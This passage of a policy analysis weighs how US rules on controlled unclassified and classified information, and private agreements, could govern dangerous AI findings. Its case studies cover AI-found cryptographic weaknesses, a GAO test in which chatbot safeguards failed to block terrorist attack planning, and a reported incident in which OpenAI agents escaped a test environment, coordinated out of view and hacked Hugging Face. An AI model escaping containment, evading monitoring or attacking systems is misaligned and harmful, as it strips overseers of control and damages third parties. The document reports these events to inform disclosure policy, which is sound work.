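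Agencies must now send each waiver to ISOO within 30 days of the circumstances that made it necessary. If ISOO finds that a waiver breaks the rules, the agency has 60 days to fix or withdraw it. ISOO will also keep a public collection of waivers on its website, so outsiders will be able to see when an agency has stopped marking its files.

ISOO has become more active. It issued another notice on 4 November 2026, about how agencies report the names of their CUI officials. It is too early to know whether any of this has changed what staff do. The new duties also give ISOO, a small office, more policies and waivers to review.

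### Marking too much

An agency can fail by leaving the details of a working attack unprotected, or just as badly by putting "CUI" on a result that the public should see. The second failure gets less attention because it doesn't enable an attack, but it can keep a warning from the people who need it. Engineers who see the same banner on harmless and dangerous documents will also soon stop paying attention to it.

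The CUI rule prohibits deliberate over-marking. Under section 2002.20(a)(6) of the Code of Federal Regulations, agencies must not mark information as CUI to conceal illegality, negligence or incompetence, or anything disreputable that would embarrass a person, an agency, the government or its partners. They also must not mark it for any purpose except to follow the law that authorizes the control. An AI developer that works with CAISI is arguably a partner, so CAISI could not mark a test result just to spare the developer bad publicity.

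It is hard to prove that an official marked a document to hide an embarrassing result, and such documents often contain information that the government may legitimately protect. If CAISI finds that a model lied to its testers, the write-up will probably include confidential details of how the developer trained it. An official could mark the whole document as proprietary business information and truthfully cite an authorizing law. The better practice is to mark only the paragraphs about training and leave the finding unmarked.

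An official who carelessly marks a harmless table as CUI has misused the label. But agencies have more reason to punish someone whose unmarked document ends up with an attacker than someone who marked too much. A nervous official will therefore tend to mark a doubtful document, even though Executive Order 13556 calls for leaving it unmarked when the doubt is significant.

A CUI marking doesn't currently decide whether an agency must release a record under FOIA. In 2026 the Pentagon proposed a law that would let the defense secretary withhold CUI from the public, according to CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* (2026). If Congress passed it, a wrong marking could do much more to keep a record secret. The proposal wouldn't directly cover CAISI's files, because CAISI belongs to Commerce, but the NSA, which decides which AI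 models count as covered frontier models, is part of the Defense Department.

### Challenging a marking

Under section 2002.50, an authorized holder who believes in good faith that a document is marked incorrectly, or should be marked and isn't, can notify the agency that sent it. If another agency designated the information, the sender must pass the challenge on to that agency. The agency handling the challenge must acknowledge it, say when it expects to answer, let the challenger explain their reasons, and give contact details for the official who will decide.

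If the challenger and the agency still disagree, section 2002.52 applies. The parties should first try to settle the matter within a reasonable time. Either can then refer it to ISOO, which consults everyone affected and decides. If an intelligence agency is involved, ISOO must also consult the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The losing party can appeal to the president through the director of OMB. Some authorizing laws have their own dispute procedures, which agencies must use instead.

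The system is generous on paper, since an engineer at a software company could start a dispute that reaches the president. Its weakness is that the rule sets no deadline for an agency's decision or for ISOO's, and everyone must keep obeying the disputed marking until the dispute is resolved. A developer that wants to warn its customers about a flaw can't wait for an appeal to the White House. The delay is more worrying because ISOO lacks records showing that it resolves disputes promptly.

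The process is also designed for challengers who already hold the document. A university researcher who has only heard about a CAISI report is not an authorized holder and may not know what the report says or how CAISI marked it. The researcher also cannot sue to enforce the CUI rule, because it creates no right enforceable in court against the government, according to the copy on CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces federal regulations. Outsiders can only file FOIA requests or turn to the press or Congress.

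### What over-marking would cost outside AI researchers

Suppose a developer announces a new model and says government testers at CAISI found no serious biological risk. To check the claim, a university team needs to know how many times the testers tried, whether the developer had switched off the model's safeguards, and what score would have counted as a serious risk. None of these details would teach anyone to make a virus, but if CAISI has marked the entire report as CUI, the team can't see them.

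The team could request the report under FOIA, and CAISI would have to judge it on its contents. But the answer could take months, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. The team could instead repeat the tests itself, but that costs money, and outside researchers may not get the model version that developers give CAISI, which has no safeguards. A developer whose claim is true suffers as well, because independent experts can't confirm it.

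A researcher who signed an agreement with CAISI and read the marked report would know more than an outsider but could speak less freely. If the researcher found a serious mistake by the testers, they could tell CAISI but couldn't publish criticism that restated the marked results, since a paraphrase of CUI is still CUI. They could challenge the marking but would have to stay quiet about those results during the challenge.

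Classified information has a similar problem. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* argues that excessive secrecy prevents the public and lawmakers from judging whether the government's actions are lawful or effective. An over-marked CUI report should be easier to obtain under FOIA than a classified one, but there may be many more over-marked CUI reports if officials can mark them without the care that classification is supposed to require.

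### Whether a small program could do better

Most of this record concerns huge organizations that handle everything from tax returns to missile drawings. CAISI would arguably have a much easier job, because it would produce relatively few findings and the people marking them would understand the science. A short guide with worked examples could show them how to protect the steps of an attack while publishing the test score. A second tester could check every marking before a document left the building, which no one could do for all the Defense Department's emails. CAISI also belongs to a department that reports having its policy and protections in place.

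This reply is partly right, because a small and competent team should be able to avoid the worst problems at the Defense Department, such as poor training and missing markings. But being small doesn't guarantee good work. Among the 82 agencies in ISOO's report, the tiny Barry Goldwater scholarship foundation had completed all three steps, while the Commission of Fine Arts had not started any. One agency that ISOO inspected in 2024 had a single small team in charge of classified information, industrial security, physical security and CUI, and the security office kept losing staff. ISOO concluded that it lacked the resources and management support to oversee its classified program properly.

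Even a finding that CAISI marked carefully could also leak from a partner agency's unfinished computer system, or stall because an official at another agency misread the dissemination marking. CAISI could limit these risks by sending full details only to agencies that have completed all three steps, and a summary to the rest.

A small program has a conflict of interest that might be weaker in a large one. CAISI needs developers' permission to test their models, so it has a reason to keep them happy, and the officials who negotiate access may be close to those who decide what to mark as CUI. A developer will rarely complain that CAISI has hidden too much about its product. Outside researchers have the strongest reason to object, but they can't use the challenge process.

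Somebody outside CAISI should therefore check its markings. Each year, the Commerce Department's inspector general could review a random sample of findings with help from people who understand the science. The inspector general could publish how often CAISI had marked a harmless result and how often it had left a dangerous one unmarked, without revealing the findings. With only a few hundred documents to choose from, the review would take a small team a few weeks.

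## Stricter unclassified regimes created by statute

Congress can set fines and prison terms for disclosing unclassified information, and it has done so for some security details of nuclear sites. Related laws protect security information about transport and chemical plants. When an agency holds such information, it is generally CUI Specified. Unlike the CUI rule, these laws can also bind people who have never signed an agreement with the government.

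### Safeguards Information

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants, may restrict information only where a law lets it. In 1980, Congress let it restrict "safeguards information" under section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act. According to the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, this term covers a plant's detailed measures for protecting nuclear material and the location of certain equipment vital to its safety. The NRC may control these details only if their release could reasonably be expected to cause significant harm by making theft, diversion or sabotage significantly more likely.

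A power company that maps its own alarm sensors creates Safeguards Information, even if the map never leaves the site. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Safeguards Information* requires anyone who "produces, receives, or acquires" such information to protect it, and the NRC can fine violators even if they hold no license.

Readers don't need a security clearance, but they must have a need to know, and most must also pass an FBI criminal records check and a background check of their trustworthiness. Storage rules are also stricter than for CUI Basic. The Code of Federal Regulations generally requires unattended documents to be kept in a locked security container, and it bars computers that process them from connecting to any network that unauthorized people can use. An AI developer could meet that standard with a safe and a few dedicated laptops, but it could not use its ordinary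 chat channels.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) kept the maximum civil penalty at $372,240 per violation, per day. The U.S. Code's *Violation of sections* also allows up to two years in prison for a willful violation, or up to 20 if the offender meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

Safeguards Information is exempt from FOIA, but section 147 limits the secrecy. The NRC must apply only the minimum restrictions needed, and it must justify each new rule to Congress and present alternatives. It can't use the section to keep information from the responsible congressional committees, and courts can review whether the section applies.

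Outsiders can still struggle to use the information. In 2011 a federal appeals court upheld the NRC's refusal to hold a closed hearing for San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a citizens' group. The group wanted to use sensitive security information to challenge the NRC's study of a possible terrorist attack on spent fuel at the Diablo Canyon plant in California.

### Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information

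Section 148 of the same act, added in 1981, gives the Energy Department a similar power over information about the nuclear weapons complex. It covers the design and security of certain facilities, and weapon details that the government has declassified but doesn't want to circulate. Congress narrowed the section in 1983 to atomic energy defense programs.

The department's rules are limited to the government's information, although the section itself doesn't expressly set that limit. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* (2022) covers only facts and concepts that the government owns, controls, or produced, or that others produced for it. A company's self-funded study therefore falls outside these rules, however sensitive its subject, although it might still contain Restricted Data.

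Access is easier to get than for Safeguards Information. Readers must need the information for official duties or other government-authorized work, but the rules require no general background check. Foreign nationals can qualify, for example by working for a federal contractor or for an organization that has a formal agreement with the government. Anyone who does not qualify can apply in writing for "limited access" to specific information, and within 30 days the department must either answer or give a date for its decision. The information may be stored in a locked desk drawer.

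The penalties are nearly as severe as the NRC's. The U.S. Code originally capped the fine at $100,000 per violation, and the Department of Energy's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2024) raised the cap to $337,966. That figure is probably still current, because agencies received no inflation adjustment for 2026. The criminal penalties match those for Safeguards Information, and this information is also exempt from FOIA.

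These rules do more than the CUI rule to prevent over-marking. An official must pass a test before applying the label and must requalify within three years. Officials may not use the label to hide mistakes, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. Basic science and documents already widely available to the public are exempt. The department can still control facts from a public document when they appear in an unpublished one.

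### Sensitive Security Information

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and the Coast Guard run a broader regime for transport. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Sensitive Security Information* (2023) lists 16 types of information, including airport security plans, screening test results and threat reports. The regulation applies directly to airlines, ports and many other private companies, and to their current and former employees.

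Some privately written documents are covered before the government has seen them. If a port hires a consultant to look for weaknesses and plans to give the report to the Department of Homeland Security for a federal security program, the report is covered. Transport research can be covered if either that department or the Department of Transportation funded, approved or merely "accepted" it.

People need a transport security reason to see the information, such as guarding an airport or advising an airline on the rules. TSA may also require a background check. The information can be stored in a locked desk, cabinet or room. It is exempt from FOIA, though TSA may release a document with the sensitive parts blacked out. A leaker faces a civil penalty or an order to retrieve the information, but the regulation doesn't make leaking a crime.

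This regime has drawn repeated complaints about secrecy. In *Gilmore v. Gonzales* (2006), a traveler challenged the rule that passengers must show identification. The government would not let him read the rule because it was Sensitive Security Information. A federal appeals court read it in private and ruled against him. A 2014 staff report for the House Oversight Committee, *Pseudo-Classification of Executive Branch Documents*, found that TSA had improperly applied the label to some information to avoid releasing it, and had released other information against the advice of its own specialists.

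In January 2015, John Roth, then the inspector general of Homeland Security, objected when TSA blacked out parts of his audit of computer security at John F. Kennedy airport. He argued that the passages described weaknesses found in almost any system, and that TSA had allowed similar details in earlier reports. An agency that controlled AI findings could easily make the same mistake by blacking out a general description of how jailbreaks work.

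Air marshal Robert MacLean won his whistleblower case because TSA's rules on sensitive security information, not a statute, forbade his disclosure. If Congress wants CAISI's testers to keep the same protection, an AI law should therefore leave the ban on disclosure to agency rules.

### Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information

The chemical regime was designed for documents that private companies wrote about themselves. Under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, high-risk plants had to assess their weaknesses and write security plans. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical-terrorism vulnerability information* (2024) covers these assessments and plans, whether or not the plant has sent them to the government. It also binds anyone who obtains the information and knows, or should know, what it is. A reporter who received a leaked security plan could therefore have a legal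 duty to protect it.

Readers need a reason connected with chemical security. The Department of Homeland Security may also require a background check or, for people outside the federal government, a nondisclosure agreement. Documents go in a secure container such as a safe and are exempt from FOIA. A leak can bring a civil penalty but is not a crime under the regulation. When the government sues a plant to enforce the standards, a judge may let it replace sensitive passages with a summary. In unrelated lawsuits the information is unavailable unless the department agrees, so neighbors suing a plant over an explosion might never see its own warning about a weak fence.

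But the law behind the chemical program was temporary. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023), the House voted 409 to 1 for a two-year extension, but a senator blocked the bill on 26 July 2023 and the program expired two days later. The Press Herald identified the senator as Rand Paul, who has also resisted a simple renewal of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. Paul argued that the chemical rules favored big businesses over new competitors, and that companies would protect their plants without being required to.

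The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the program, no longer inspects plants and can't make them carry out their security plans, according to its page *Chemical-Terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI)*. Vetting for links to terrorism also stopped. The agency had been checking about 9,000 names a month, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA again prioritizes resilience in times of uncertainty for national chemical security*. It estimated that in the first four months, plants had to decide whether to give about 36,000 employees access without those checks. The program had not returned by September 2026, when GAO's *Chemical Security* recommended that Homeland Security offer plants voluntary vetting.

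It is less clear whether documents that plants had already submitted are still protected. *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, still contained the rules in August 2026, but the provision that protected the documents was part of the same temporary law. A plant that described its weak points to the government in 2020 can't be sure that this provision would still block a FOIA request or support a fine for a leak. Other FOIA exemptions, such as the one for confidential business information, might still apply. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act avoids this problem because its protection continues after the Act expires.

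### How the regimes compare with CUI Basic

The chemical column shows the rules as written, not what the government can enforce since the lapse.

| | CUI Basic | Safeguards Information | Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information | Sensitive Security Information | Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Binds a company's own information?** | No, unless the company produced it for the government | Yes | No, under the department's rules | Yes, for listed types | Yes |
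| **Who may see it** | People with a lawful government purpose | People with a need to know | People with official or government-authorized work, or individual approval | People with a transport security need | People with a chemical security need |
| **Checks on readers** | No federal check | FBI records check and background check | No general background check | Background check optional | Background check and nondisclosure agreement optional |
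| **Storage** | Controlled space or one physical barrier | Locked security container, isolated computer | Locked drawer or cabinet | Locked desk, cabinet or room | Safe or similar container |
| **Exempt from FOIA?** | Not because of the marking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Maximum civil penalty** | None under the CUI rule | $372,240 per violation, per day | $337,966 per violation | Regulation sets no amount | Regulation sets no amount |
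| **Criminal penalty** | None under the CUI rule | 2 years, or 20 with intent to harm the country | 2 years, or 20 with intent to harm the country | None in the regulation | None in the regulation |

### What an AI statute would have to define

Congress could copy the harm test from section 147 and control a finding only if its release would significantly increase the likelihood of a harm such as a mass-casualty attack. The law should cover working methods, such as the laboratory steps for making a virus more dangerous or a prompt that reliably gets a model to provide them. Test scores and general conclusions should stay public.

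Section 148 allows the Energy Secretary to consider how likely the harm would be if the information had never been available. For AI, the comparable question would be whether a model's instructions add anything to what an attacker could already find in published papers. An AI law could also treat repaired flaws differently from open ones. The Code of Federal Regulations protects details of uncorrected weaknesses at nuclear plants, but requires a separate assessment once the plant has fixed them, partly because other plants may have similar systems. Similarly, a jailbreak that one developer has fixed may still work on another developer's model.

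The nuclear model would bind anyone who made a dangerous finding, including a student working alone at home. A narrower law could bind only large AI developers and people who knowingly receive a controlled finding from them or from the government. This would leave some dangerous discoveries uncontrolled, but it would be much easier to enforce, because the government can't inspect laboratories it doesn't know about. Congress would need a public test for which developers the law covers. The classified threshold in Executive Order 14409 would not work, because it would be unfair to fine a company for misunderstanding a test it wasn't allowed to read.

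CAISI has the technical knowledge to run such a regime, but it relies on developers' goodwill for access to their models and might hesitate to fine them. Congress could let CAISI advise on which findings are dangerous and give another Commerce Department office the power to impose penalties. Anyone who marks findings should have to pass a test first, and a company accused of a violation should be able to reply and request a hearing before paying a penalty. The Energy Department's rules include both of these safeguards.

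**Access for outside researchers.** Under the transport and chemical rules, a person's need to know usually depends on work that the government has approved or recognized. If Congress used that wording for AI, a university team seeking to check CAISI's conclusions might not qualify. The law should therefore recognize independent evaluation as a reason for access. A team could apply in writing, pass a background check and receive an answer within 30 days. CAISI might refuse a team for having criticized it, so someone outside CAISI should hear appeals. In NRC hearings, the presiding officer settles disputes over who needs to know. Researchers should be free to publish their conclusions after removing the dangerous method.

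Each controlled finding should have an expiry or review date. Under the nuclear rules, a shipment schedule stops being Safeguards Information ten days after the last shipment in the series. The details of a software flaw could lose protection 60 days after the patch, whereas a biological method might need a review every few years. The law itself should also expire unless Congress renews it, because nobody can predict which AI findings will still be dangerous in ten years. But the lapse of the chemical security program showed that one senator can help end a program that almost the entire House supports, so an expiry clause should end the agency's power to control new findings without removing protection from those it already holds.

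### Free speech, vague rules and the cost to research

The First Amendment is the most serious legal obstacle to controlling private findings. A government order forbidding a developer to publish its own discovery would be a prior restraint, which blocks speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards, and American courts rarely allow one. In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The 1979 injunction against *The Progressive* was an exception.

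Punishing someone after publication is also difficult. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who had broadcast an illegally recorded phone call, because the call concerned a public issue and he had played no part in the recording. By that reasoning, a journalist who published a leaked report on a deceptive AI model would have a strong defense if they had played no part in the leak.

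The survival of the nuclear and transport regimes doesn't show that courts would accept similar controls on AI research. Power companies and airports rarely want to publish their security plans, so they have little reason to challenge the rules, but AI researchers often do research in order to publish it.

The government has much more freedom to restrict people who have promised secrecy. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writing for review before publication, even though the government didn't claim that his book contained classified information. An AI law would therefore be legally safest where it covered findings people received from the government under a secrecy agreement.

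For private findings, the best reply to the First Amendment objection is a narrow law that quickly gives courts the final decision. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a censor who wants to ban a film must go to court promptly and prove that the ban is justified. An AI law could similarly give the government ten days to seek an order against publishing a specific method, after which the developer could publish. A court might uphold such an order for instructions that would let a small group start a pandemic. It would be much less likely to block evidence that a popular model deceives its users, because the public has a strong interest in knowing that.

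A narrow law could still be vague. "Significantly increasing the likelihood" of an attack is a matter of judgment, and two biologists might disagree about whether a paragraph of laboratory advice meets the test. The transport and chemical rules also let officials designate information that isn't on the regulation's list. If an AI law contained a similar clause, a researcher might learn that a finding was covered only after publishing it.

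Congress can't remove this uncertainty, but it can prevent people from being punished for honest mistakes. The criminal penalties for nuclear information apply only to willful violations, and an AI law could limit fines in the same way. The agency could publish examples of what is and isn't covered, and give researchers a binding answer about a draft within a few days. If it missed the deadline, the researcher could publish without penalty.

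Even a clear law could discourage useful research. In 2008, Boston's transit authority persuaded a federal judge to stop three MIT students from presenting weaknesses in its fare cards at a hacker conference. The order prevented the talk but did not keep the information secret, because attendees already had the students' slides. Another judge let the order lapse ten days later, after the conference had ended. Researchers who know of the case might choose a less controversial subject than AI models. Companies might also search less for hazards if each one they found brought new storage duties and the risk of a fine.

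A safe harbor would be the best answer to this problem. The law could protect anyone who tests a model in good faith and reports a dangerous method to its developer or CAISI, and it could exempt basic science, as the Energy Department does. Research may also fare worse without a statute. The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models ended up cutting off every customer, including researchers. A law that let officials restrict only the description of the bypass might have interrupted much less work, although it would not have fixed the model.

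## Three AI findings under CUI, classification and private agreements

Congress has passed no such law, so a company that discovers something dangerous has to use existing arrangements. It can give the finding to an agency, which may mark its copy as CUI or try to classify it, or it can share the finding under a private agreement. In the second half of 2026, developers and federal investigators made three very different kinds of findings, and enough is known about them to compare how well each arrangement would work.

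### Private agreements

The simplest private arrangement is a nondisclosure agreement between the finder and whoever needs the details. Two companies can sign one in a day if their lawyers are willing. It can cover a discovery that the finder made alone and at its own expense, which CUI and classification normally can't. If the recipient breaks the agreement, the finder can sue for damages or ask a court to stop further disclosure, but the breach is not in itself a crime.

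Security teams often use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams. Recipients may not share information labeled red. Amber lets them share it with people in their organization and its clients who need it, and a stricter amber label excludes the clients. Green allows sharing within a wider community, such as hospital security staff, and clear allows publication. The protocol has no storage rules or penalties, so it works mainly because people who ignore the labels stop receiving warnings.

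In 2024 the White House's cyber office said federal agencies would honor these labels on cybersecurity information that companies volunteer, as far as the law allows. The labels don't replace CUI markings, so an amber report that qualified as CUI would need both.

AI developers also have a standing agreement. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, announced that all its members had agreed to share information about flaws in their models, threats to those models and dangerous new capabilities. Its members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These companies can warn each other about a jailbreak without a new negotiation, but the agreement doesn't extend to a hospital or a firm that synthesizes DNA.

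The usual private method for handling software flaws is coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder tells the maintainer in confidence and sets a publication date, which gives the maintainer a reason to fix the flaw quickly. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws, normally allows 90 days, and the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University allows 45.

| | CUI | Classification | Private agreement |
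|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Days, if a category and an agreement are ready | Months for people without clearances | Hours or days |
| **Reach** | Anyone with a lawful government purpose, unless the agency narrows it | Cleared people who need to know | Anyone the finder chooses |
| **Security** | Moderate by default | Approved safes, rooms and networks | Whatever the parties agree |
| **Legal force** | Agreements and other laws | Clearance rules, and often criminal law | Contract law, if there is a contract |
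| **Later publication** | The agency decontrols the information and approves release | An authorized official declassifies it | The finder decides, within the agreement |

The first two columns apply only to the government's information, not to a developer's original report.

### A weakness in widely used cryptography

Thousands of products rely on the same few cryptographic methods, so no single company can patch a weakness in the underlying mathematics. Anthropic made several findings about cryptography in 2026 and handled them in three ways.

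On 28 July, Anthropic openly published two attacks that its researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and the other was a new attack on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any production system, according to *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

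On 30 November, Anthropic published results on lattices, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that Anthropic had first shown the results to the US government and to outside experts called the Cryptography Incident Review Group. The MIT cryptographer Goldwasser (2026) wrote in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that the new attack would need astronomical computing resources to threaten deployed systems.

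A third group of findings is still secret. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had reported the weaknesses to the government and restricted access to them. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they found the weaknesses. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's post-quantum standards.

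This sorting makes sense, because the companies kept secret the results that affected cryptography in use, and Anthropic published the ones that didn't. But they had no public rule to follow, and another company could have sorted the same results differently.

**The reported pause.** *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the developers and the government had been talking since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

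The NSA then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause the research and confine further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarized in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied. Two sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. The joint statement did not mention a pause.

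Reuters also reported that the NSA was considering rules that would require clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and let the agency see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this field.

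The first look has a precedent. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that cryptographers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. Making this compulsory would require a legal basis other than CUI or classification. Both systems control information, but neither gives an agency a general power to stop private research.

The secret findings would fit the CUI category for information systems vulnerabilities, because federal systems depend on the same cryptography as everyone else. CAISI could have sent its copy to named cryptographers at browser makers and cloud companies within days, without waiting for clearances.

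The main problem is security. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the developers' work, according to VandeHei, and moderate protection is weakest against that kind of attacker. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, so a stolen method could expose old messages even after every company had changed its encryption.

**Classification for the secret findings.** Executive Order 13526 allows classification of information about cryptology but forbids classifying basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security. An attack on cryptography that protects government systems would clearly be related to national security, so the prohibition would not apply.

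Ownership is harder to settle. The companies found the weaknesses while testing their own models, so the NSA could classify its own analysis but would not gain control over the companies' original findings. If the NSA paid for the reported small team's work under a contract, the new results would be produced for the government and could be classified. If the team only keeps the agency informed, its work might belong entirely to the company.

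In practice, the findings seem to have stayed secret mainly through promises and goodwill. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) understood that the experts who knew the details were sworn to secrecy and risked losing access to further information if they spoke. The legal form of those promises is not public.

By VandeHei's account, the secret held for months. That is reasonable evidence that voluntary secrecy can work among a few people who value their access. It is weaker evidence that no foreign service copied the findings, since one that had would not announce it. People other than the finders and American officials also knew. Cloudflare's chief executive said his company had been briefed, and British officials confirmed the undisclosed discovery, according to Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*.

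On 2 December the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* reports that the agency did not name the affected systems and that eight large technology companies endorsed the faster transition. The NSA could leave the systems unnamed because the remedy already existed. A hospital can change its encryption without understanding the attack, but a maintainer can't patch a faulty program without knowing the fault.

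Organizations that don't know which methods are affected can't tell what to replace first. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Bitcoin still fell sharply, according to Reuters. Soghoian pointed out that NIST's statement named no algorithms, and that outsiders were trying to infer the discovery from the list of methods in the NSA's guidance. He worried that panic would lead to a rushed migration, which would cost more than a planned one and could take down important systems.

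CUI would be most useful here for information that goes beyond the public warning but doesn't reveal the attack itself. An agency could use an agreement and a dissemination list to tell the maintainers of widely used cryptographic software which algorithms are affected and how urgently to replace them. The method of attack would stay with a much smaller group under stronger protection.

Goldwasser supports careful disclosure, especially when defenders need time, but argues against slowing discovery. Cryptographers trust a system because many experts have tried and failed to break it. She also argues that mathematical discoveries can't be contained within a country or a few laboratories, so a pause would not stop an adversary from making them. The headline of Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, quotes the same objection: "No way to maintain a monopoly over math". Goldwasser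 co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which her article discloses.

The joint statement offers some support for her view, because if two companies found weaknesses separately within months, a third could too. A defender of the pause could answer that delay is still valuable while the world replaces its encryption, and that a discovery nobody has made can't be stolen. Who is right depends largely on how far behind the adversaries are. A pause gives up warning time that defenders need if adversaries are close, but a short one looks much better if they are years behind and would depend on theft.

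Whoever controls the findings, officials responsible for civilian security should have a say in how long they stay secret. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it can benefit from a weakness that stays secret. The government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose flaws it knows about, but Soghoian argues that the process favors secrecy and probably doesn't apply to attacks on mathematics.

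The flaw in the hospital scheduling program is an easier case. Coordinated disclosure would usually be enough if the developer found the flaw itself, and CUI would be useful mainly when an agency found it or had to warn several companies. A 90-day disclosure deadline would be far too short for the cryptographic weaknesses. Matishak and Martin report that a June 2026 order gives agencies until 2030 to protect their most important systems with post-quantum keys and until 2035 to finish the transition. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

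### A test showing that a model can help plan an attack

In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, reported that its investigators had used popular chatbots to develop detailed plans for terrorist attacks. The safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all failed to prevent this, according to *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026).

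GAO was right to make that conclusion public. Lawmakers and customers need to know that the safeguards failed, and an attacker gains little from the news because anyone can already try the same chatbots. The investigators' prompts and the resulting plans, however, could help an attacker who had tried the chatbots without success.

GAO can't designate its own transcripts as CUI, on the better reading of the CUI rule. The rule defines an agency by reference to a statute that, read literally, includes GAO. But it also counts parts of the legislative branch as outsiders and treats GAO as one of the bodies to which agencies may send CUI. FOIA doesn't apply to GAO, although GAO has its own rules for public requests.

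If GAO sent the transcripts to CAISI, CAISI's copy could be CUI, although attack plans fit the existing categories poorly. CAISI could then send each developer the part about its own model. It has agreements with all four companies, including xAI, which makes Grok. The industry's own channel, the Frontier Model Forum, might miss xAI, which was not among the companies that signed the Forum's agreement in 2025.

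When the finding concerns a public chatbot, fixing the flaw quickly matters more than keeping the transcript secret. Classifying the transcript wouldn't stop someone else from finding the same prompt, and it would keep the transcript from the uncleared engineers who could block the prompt. GAO or CAISI should warn the developer privately within hours and decide how to mark the transcript afterwards.

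The case for classification is stronger when CAISI tests an unreleased model with its safeguards removed. Outsiders can't reproduce that test, and the model may give far more dangerous answers than the version on sale. If it produced a workable new method for making a virus more dangerous, the write-up would be useful to an attacker for decades, and few people would need to read it. Information about weapons of mass destruction is also eligible for classification, and ownership would be less of a problem because CAISI would have created the results itself. Getting security clearances for a dozen specialists would be slow but feasible.

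The same test can produce material for several levels of protection. CAISI could publish its conclusion and a general description of the testing. Safety engineers could receive the prompts as CUI. Specialists could keep the method itself in a classified system, or destroy it after grading it.

That division works only if the prompts can't recreate the method. While the model remains available, anyone with a reliable prompt can get the answer from it, so the prompt needs as much protection as the answer. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the prompt may become harmless once the developer fixes the model. If the developer has released the weights, it can't recall the copies, and the prompt may stay dangerous for as long as people keep them.

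A developer that makes the same discovery in its own tests can consult outside biologists under a nondisclosure agreement, which would be much faster than either government system. But a private agreement leaves the decision about whether to release the model with a company that wants to sell it. Sharing the result with CAISI would give the government a chance to question that decision, although CUI would not give CAISI the power to reverse it.

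### A model that acts against its developer's intentions

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers without being asked to. According to Protect Democracy, the press described it as the first cyberattack that AI systems conceived and carried out themselves. About 1,200 AI agents coordinated on a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

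Those figures come from METR and Redwood Research's analysis, which appeared with OpenAI's report about six weeks after the incident. OpenAI explained why its safeguards had failed and described planned changes, including isolated test environments, restricted internet access and closer monitoring. It also acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

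Other developers could use the details to check whether their agents had found a way to talk to each other and whether their test environments had the same gaps. Protect Democracy argues that safety research depends on quick disclosure of this kind. The group has an interest in that argument because it is suing the government over secrecy, but this example supports the argument well.

Hugging Face needed confidentiality at first so that it could find out what the models had done and close the holes they had used before other attackers learned about them. A private exchange between the two companies could provide this, and a wait of about six weeks is close to the 45 days that the CERT Coordination Center allows before disclosing a software flaw.

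CUI would have added little, since it didn't cover OpenAI's internal records and no category clearly fits an analysis of why a model misbehaves. Classification would have been worse, because it would have prevented the engineers who needed to change their own systems from learning the lessons.

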